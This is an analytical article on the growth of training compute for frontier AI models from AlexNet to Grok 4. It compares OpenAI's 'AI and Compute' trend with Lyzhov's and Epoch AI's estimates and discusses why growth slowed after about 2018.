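| From | To | Months | Growth in compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (September 2012) | ResNeXt-101 (May 2018) | 67 | 19,000 times | 4.7 months |
| ResNeXt-101 (May 2018) | GPT-3 (May 2020) | 25 | 36 times | 4.8 months |

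ResNeXt-101 came out two weeks before "AI and Compute". So if self-play doesn't count, the largest training runs grew about as fast in the two years after OpenAI's post as they had, on average, in the years before it. OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months would then have been too short even for the period it covered.

The two midpoints give such different answers because growth was very uneven. Without the AlphaGo programs, the training compute record rose by only about a third between September 2016 and early September 2019. It then rose 36-fold in less than nine months, as Nvidia's Megatron-BERT, Google's T5, AlphaStar and finally GPT-3 set new records in turn. Removing AlphaGo Zero therefore moves the flat stretch about a year earlier rather than eliminating it, and the recovery ends with GPT-3.

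With so few points, the result depends on where in this pattern the measurement starts. A steady doubling every 4.8 months would connect AlexNet to GPT-3. GNMT used about 13 times as much compute as that trend gives for its date, so it too makes growth look faster before it and slower after it. Epoch AI's 2024 test is better evidence that growth slowed, because it used many large models instead of three.

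## How fast has training compute grown since, and why more slowly than OpenAI's trend?

Compute for the largest training runs has grown four to five times a year since GPT-3, doubling every five to six months. OpenAI's trend was 11.5 times a year, and Lyzhov's comparison of AlphaGo Zero with GPT-3 gave less than 1.2 times a year. Estimates for the most recent models are uncertain because developers now publish little about their training runs.

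### Two trends or one?

Sevilla and colleagues made the first large reassessment, in February 2022. All six of them were in the seven-person team that founded Epoch AI later that year. They collected 123 machine-learning systems going back to 1952, about eight times as many as OpenAI's original fifteen, and sorted those since 2010 into two groups:

| Group | Systems | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth a year |
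|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) | 4.3 times |
| Very large models, September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) | 2.3 times |

The group of very large models began with the first version of AlphaGo, at about a hundred times the compute of ordinary models.

Sevilla and colleagues thought this division explained why OpenAI and Lyzhov, who had each assumed a single trend, reached such different results. OpenAI's trend line started among ordinary models and ended among very large ones, so it counted the jump between the groups as growth. Roughly, a doubling time of 5.7 months gives 10.6 doublings between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, and a hundredfold jump adds another 6.6. That makes 17.3 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.5 months, close to OpenAI's figure of 3.4. Lyzhov compared two models that both came after the jump, so he measured only the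 slower growth within the larger group.

Another, simpler reading was that all models followed a single trend, doubling about every 4 months until December 2017 and about every 5 months afterwards. Sevilla and colleagues preferred to separate the very large models because they believed a sharp increase in funding explained them. They also thought the separation better predicted what happened after 2017, since Lyzhov had found that a single trend did not continue.

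Neither reading fits their figures especially well. Among very large models, the doubling time was 3.0 months up to December 2017 and 8.7 months after it. The slowdown therefore remains when the groups are separated, although the earlier figure comes from only seven systems, including the AlphaGo programs. For all models together, the doubling time was 3.7 months before that date and 4.5 months after it, but 5.7 months over the whole period. The overall doubling time can be longer than that of either half only because the later trend line starts at about a twentieth of the level where the earlier one ends. That drop may be due more to which systems were in the sample than to how developers behaved.

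They acknowledged that the division was uncertain. They picked out the very large models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. They listed thirteen systems, among them OpenAI Five and Google's Switch, that could reasonably go in either group. Other thresholds made little difference to the growth rates, but they thought the slower growth of the very large models might still be noise. Epoch AI's current figure for AlphaGo Zero is much lower, below even the level at which the very large models started, which further weakens the case for two groups.

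### Growth among the ten largest models

Epoch AI replaced this division in 2024, when it had three times as many compute estimates. Its top-ten definition of a frontier model requires no judgment about what makes a model unusually large. Training compute for frontier models grew by a factor of 5.3 a year between 2010 and May 2024. After the 2018 slowdown, it grew by a factor of roughly 4.2 a year, excluding the AlphaGo programs. The growth factor was 4.1 a year for notable models of all sizes, and about 5 a year for the largest models from both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Epoch AI recommended a factor of 4 to 5 a year as a summary and starting point for forecasts.

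Training compute for language models seemed to grow much faster, at 9.5 times a year from June 2017. Epoch AI attributed this to language models starting small and catching up with the largest models of other kinds in about 2020, after which compute for the biggest language models grew about 5 times a year. Starting the count in June 2017 probably exaggerates the faster growth, because it leaves out Google's 2016 translation system, GNMT, which used more compute than any later language model in Epoch AI's table until July 2019.

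Epoch AI also checked its growth rates by projecting forward from GPT-3 to two later record-setting models:

| | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Gemini Ultra (December 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection at 4 times a year | 1 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Projection at 5 times a year | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the actual compute | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |

The match is good, but the growth rates came from data that already included both models, so this was not a real forecast. Epoch AI acknowledged that someone using only data up to mid-2020 would have found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for frontier models. Those rates imply between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. The estimate for GPT-4 is inside that range, but the range is too wide for this to be a strong test.

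### The largest runs since GPT-3

These are the successive records in Epoch AI's table, leaving out two that beat the previous one by less than 10%:

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| FLAN 137B | Google | September 2021 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
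| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

Growth was as uneven as before. The record for training compute rose by only a fifth in the fifteen months after GPT-3, then grew more than fivefold in a month.

On its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch AI estimates that training compute among the five largest language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6 times), doubling every 5.2 months. The dashboard may not reflect much data from 2026. Epoch AI puts the total increase at about 10,000-fold, which growth at that rate from the start of 2020 would have reached by late 2025.

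Grok 4 seems to be the largest training run with a public compute estimate. Epoch AI still called it the largest known run in a summary that links to survey data from July 2026. Newer models may well have used more compute. A November 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of its capability index, but neither developer has said how much compute its model took.

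Even the figure for Grok 4 is uncertain. Epoch AI labels its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. According to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, some people thought xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, while other estimates were closer to 10^26. With Epoch AI's figure, compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The factor would be 3.1 with 10^26 FLOP and 4.9 with 10^27.

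### How Grok 4 compares with both predictions

Grok 4 came out almost eight years after AlphaGo Zero, long enough for OpenAI's trend and Lyzhov's near-stall to lead to very different predictions:

| Projection to July 2025 | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend, starting from AlphaGo Zero | 3 × 10^31 | 60,000 times more |
| OpenAI's trend, starting from GPT-3 | 8.5 × 10^28 | 170 times more |
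| Growth from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, continued | 7 × 10^23 | 700 times less |

Counting doublings from AlphaGo Zero, Grok 4's training compute is further from OpenAI's trend than from the near-stall pace of 2017–2020, but about half of the shortfall against OpenAI's trend had built up before GPT-3 came out. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, compute doubled about 10.7 times, compared with 18 doublings on OpenAI's trend and about one at the 2017–2020 pace. A forecast for the five years after GPT-3 based on Lyzhov's result would therefore have been less accurate than one that continued OpenAI's trend, although both would have been far off.

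OpenAI's trend was unlikely to last until 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. The trend implied a run 60,000 times larger, which at the same price per operation would cost about $30 trillion, roughly the yearly output of the US economy.

### Why growth slowed

Cost explains why growth could not return to OpenAI's trend for long, but it is a weaker explanation for why growth slowed from about 2018. Lohn and Musser estimated that a model on the trend line when GPT-3 came out would have used 20,000 petaflop/s-days and cost $9.4 million, which Google or Microsoft could easily have paid. A model on the trend line would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, and by October 2022 it would have cost more than the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion US fusion laboratory.

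In May 2020, their trend line was only 5.5 times above GPT-3's training compute, which may be why they wrote that the 3.4-month doubling time had continued "more or less uninterrupted" until then. A line that starts from AlphaGo Zero is about 370 times above GPT-3. At their prices, a training run of that size would have cost about $600 million, so cost could have mattered earlier for anyone trying to stay on the line from AlphaGo Zero.

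Much smaller sums could also be an obstacle. After training GPT-3, OpenAI found that a bug had left some test material in the training data. As Sevilla and colleagues note, OpenAI decided that retraining the model would be too expensive, although an outside estimate put the cost of a run at only about $4.6 million. A research team could evidently spend much less on one model than its company could afford in principle.

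The supply of chips, which Lohn and Musser also cited, looks like a limit on later growth too, because they estimated that about 35 million AI chips a year were reaching data centers, far more than any single run used at the time. Their third obstacle, the difficulty of coordinating a run across many chips, fits the timing of the slowdown better. Sevilla and colleagues likewise suspected that developers needed time to build large clusters and learn to divide a model among thousands of chips.

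Epoch AI gave a similar explanation in 2024, though it was not confident in it. It suggested that until about 2018, experiments were small compared with the existing hardware, so developers could increase training compute quickly by using more of that hardware. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to arrive.

Its current compute figures fit the account fairly well. GNMT in 2016 and ResNeXt-101 in 2018 both used less than 10^22 FLOP, and no model in the table passed that level until September 2019. Eight months later, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on what Lohn and Musser describe as effectively one of the world's five largest supercomputers. AlphaGo Zero is an exception if self-play counts, since it passed 10^22 FLOP in 2017. But self-play games can run independently, so DeepMind did not need to connect all its chips as closely as training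 a single large network requires.

Epoch AI has also broken down growth since 2018 into its sources:

| Source of growth | Increase a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | about 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 times | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | about 27% |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the three increases multiply. Their product is slightly below the measured growth of 4.2 times a year because Epoch AI does not have all three figures for every model. If run length and chip speed had grown at these rates, keeping to OpenAI's trend would have required 5.3 times as many chips each year as the year before.

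That is easy from a small base, such as the two chips used for AlexNet. It is much harder from the scale of GPT-4, for which OpenAI used roughly 25,000 chips, according to leaked data cited by Transformer. At a growth rate of 5.3 times a year, a single run in July 2025 would have needed about 1.2 million chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 in total at the start of that year.

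Training runs can't keep getting longer forever either. Epoch AI estimates that training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because chips and methods improve so quickly that starting later would be better. It expects the largest runs to reach that length in about 2027. Run length has lately grown by a factor of 1.4 a year. If it stopped growing, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless developers added chips faster.

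### Did growth pause again in 2025?

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 had six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how developers trained their models. Most had spent about 100 times more compute on pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, than on the post-training that follows. From about September 2024, new ways of training models to reason made post-training so much more productive that developers could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI was under pressure to release something quickly, so it applied these methods to a smaller model.

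A shortage of chips also limited training compute. Josh You estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and said that tying up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". OpenAI also needed those chips for experiments and to serve its users. He did not expect a new pre-training run of that size until 2027.

But the best models were no longer the largest. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meanwhile, the record for training compute rose tenfold between Gemini Ultra and Grok 4, doubling every 5.8 months, so growth in the largest runs did not slow before July 2025.

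The evidence after that date is much weaker. If nobody had trained a larger model than Grok 4 by November 2026, growth since GPT-3 would average 3.1 times a year. If training compute instead grew 5 times a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Epoch AI expected the pause at OpenAI to be short, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but without compute figures that would show whether this prediction was right.

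Post-training also raises the same counting problem as AlphaGo Zero. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the results, so much of the compute goes into generating data. Epoch AI similarly asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data. Analysts could now disagree about a model's training compute even if they knew everything its developer had done.

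Spending figures make a long pause in the growth of overall computing unlikely, but they are weak evidence about the size of individual runs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. However, most of a developer's research computing goes into experiments and other work before the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the final runs' share at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12% and 23% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. A company could therefore greatly increase its research computing without training a larger model, or train a much larger model by shifting more of its budget to the final run.

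Chip supply is growing more slowly than the training trend. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Leading developers can outpace the growth in supply for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half.
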